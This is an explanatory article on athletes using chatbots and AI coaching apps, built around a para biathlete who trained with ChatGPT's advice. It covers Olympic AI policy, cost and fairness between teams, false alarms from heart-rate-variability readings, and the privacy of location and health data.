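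Using software for help during a race is different from using it to prepare. Chess players prepare with computers for months, but a player who consults a phone during a game loses it. The distinction is harder to apply in para biathlon, because a vision-impaired skier already races with a guide who talks to him. Software could do the guide's job by calling out the bends or the coach's by suggesting a pace, but an athlete would need a ruling from the IBU before racing with either. The same would presumably apply to a private aiming aid. Vision-impaired skiers already aim by an electronic tone, but according to the IBU they all use the same standardised rifles.

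Olympic policy encourages the use of AI in training. The International Olympic Committee's *Olympic AI Agenda*, published in 2024, promises "personalised coaching and tailor-made training" for athletes worldwide. It calls for AI that is safe, accountable, fair and respectful of privacy, and it lists job displacement among the ethical questions, but it sets no limit on how athletes may train with AI. It names the IPC, which runs the Paralympics, as one of the bodies invited to take part. At least four members of the agenda's working group came from Deloitte and Intel, which were both Olympic sponsors, so its enthusiasm for AI is not surprising.

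The IOC later held a forum on AI in Lausanne, with sessions on coaching and training. The International Fair Play Committee's *First Olympic Movement AI Engagement Forum in Lausanne* says that privacy and competitive fairness need clear regulations, especially for biometric data, and that AI should aid human judgment, not replace it. This principle is easy to accept, but it doesn't address what an athlete should do when their coach is away.

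### Who gains from a cheap adviser

The fairness argument for chatbots is strong. *Characteristics and perceived suitability of artificial intelligence-driven sports coaches* points out that cost and availability limit who can have a human coach. A chatbot is available all day, and six months of the cheaper paid ChatGPT plan would have cost Murashkovskyi $120. No federation could hire a nutritionist for that. The Pro plan, at $200 a month, would have cost $1,200, a serious expense for many athletes but still far less than a salary.

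Rich teams can buy the same subscription, and they also have laboratory tests, years of records and staff who can tell when an answer is wrong. Cyclingnews' *How to turn an AI into your personal coach* says that even teams in the WorldTour, the top level of road cycling, now use AI. Whether chatbots narrow the gap between rich and poor teams depends on which teams gain more from the advice. A team with no nutritionist probably gains more from a rough calorie count than a team with three nutritionists gains from a better one. Rich teams may gain more from training plans, because they can give the model a month of good data instead of a screenshot.

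A chatbot's usefulness also depends on the athlete's language and country. Murashkovskyi wrote to ChatGPT in Ukrainian, but language models learn from far more English text, so they may handle specialised terms less well in Ukrainian. An athlete who reads both languages can ask the same question in each and compare the answers. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so Dang, who beat Murashkovskyi, would have needed a Chinese alternative such as DeepSeek if he had wanted to use a chatbot.

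The worst outcome for poorer teams would be if an official saw the headlines about the medal and decided to buy a chatbot subscription instead of hiring a nutritionist. The next skier may not have Murashkovskyi's scientific training to help catch the chatbot's mistakes.

### Coaching apps in 2026

Since Murashkovskyi's season ended, companies have automated much of the work he did by hand. In June 2026, Strava let users connect their training records to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and ask questions about them, according to Gadget's *Strava gets an AI running coach* (2026). Strava had already bought Runna, an app that writes running plans, in April 2025. Strava has more than 250 million users, according to Carveth's *Strava Year in Sport 2026 Report Findings for Runners* (2026), so ordinary runners can now easily get this kind of coaching.

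Smaller products go further. *Ask ChatGPT or Claude about your own sleep, HRV and runs*, by the blogger tfk the5krunner (2026), describes freddy, which passes data from watches, rings and other sources to a chatbot. It is free for one source and costs $49 a year for all of them. Athlete Space, which is free, changes the week's sessions after illness, travel or a bad night's sleep, explains each change and sends the workouts to the athlete's watch, according to *Athlete Space is a free AI coach that replans your week* (tfk the5krunner, 2026). Murashkovskyi lost sleep to air attacks and often travelled, so this replanning would have suited him.

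These apps avoid the weakness of relying on a single screenshot, but they can overreact. One freddy user's heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, fell from 45 to 35.5 milliseconds in a week, and his chatbot held his training steady instead of increasing it. A 21% fall can mean fatigue, but it can also follow a hot night or a few drinks, and the measure fluctuates even in healthy people.

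False alarms add up. Suppose an app cancels a hard session whenever the reading is low, and ordinary variation makes it low on one morning in ten. An athlete with two hard sessions a week for 26 weeks would lose:

52 × 0.1 = 5 hard sessions

That is more than two weeks' worth of the most valuable training lost for no reason. A coach would look at the athlete, let him warm up and then decide. An app could ask him to do the same, and a buyer should check whether it does.

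There is still no good evidence that these new products make athletes faster. A convincing test would compare an app that adjusts the training plan with one that keeps it fixed, in athletes who wear the same watch and get the same amount of attention. Until someone runs such a test, the safest reason to buy an app is that it saves time.

### Health and training data

A connected app can also draw on much more data about its user than ChatGPT could get from Murashkovskyi's screenshot. *Strava*, Anthropic's page on Claude's connection to the app, lists access to the athlete's profile, activities, training zones and "activity streams", the moment-by-moment records of a session. On Strava these can include heart rate and position. Anthropic warns there that it doesn't control outside developers' tools and can't verify that they won't change.

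Location is the most sensitive data for an athlete from a country at war. In 2018, Strava's map of its users' workouts revealed the outlines of military bases. A regular route from a training base shows where a group of people will be and when. A chatbot can judge whether an interval session was too hard without this information, so athletes can switch off location sharing or paste in only their heart rate and duration, as Murashkovskyi more or less did.

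Health data can also harm a career. A coach who selects the team might read a run of bad nights as a reason to leave someone out, and a rival would like to know about a sore knee before a race. An athlete who sends such data to ChatGPT should at least turn off the setting that lets OpenAI train new models on his conversations. A coach who wants to upload a squad's sleep records should also ask the athletes first, because the data belong to them, and make sure that nobody loses a place for refusing.
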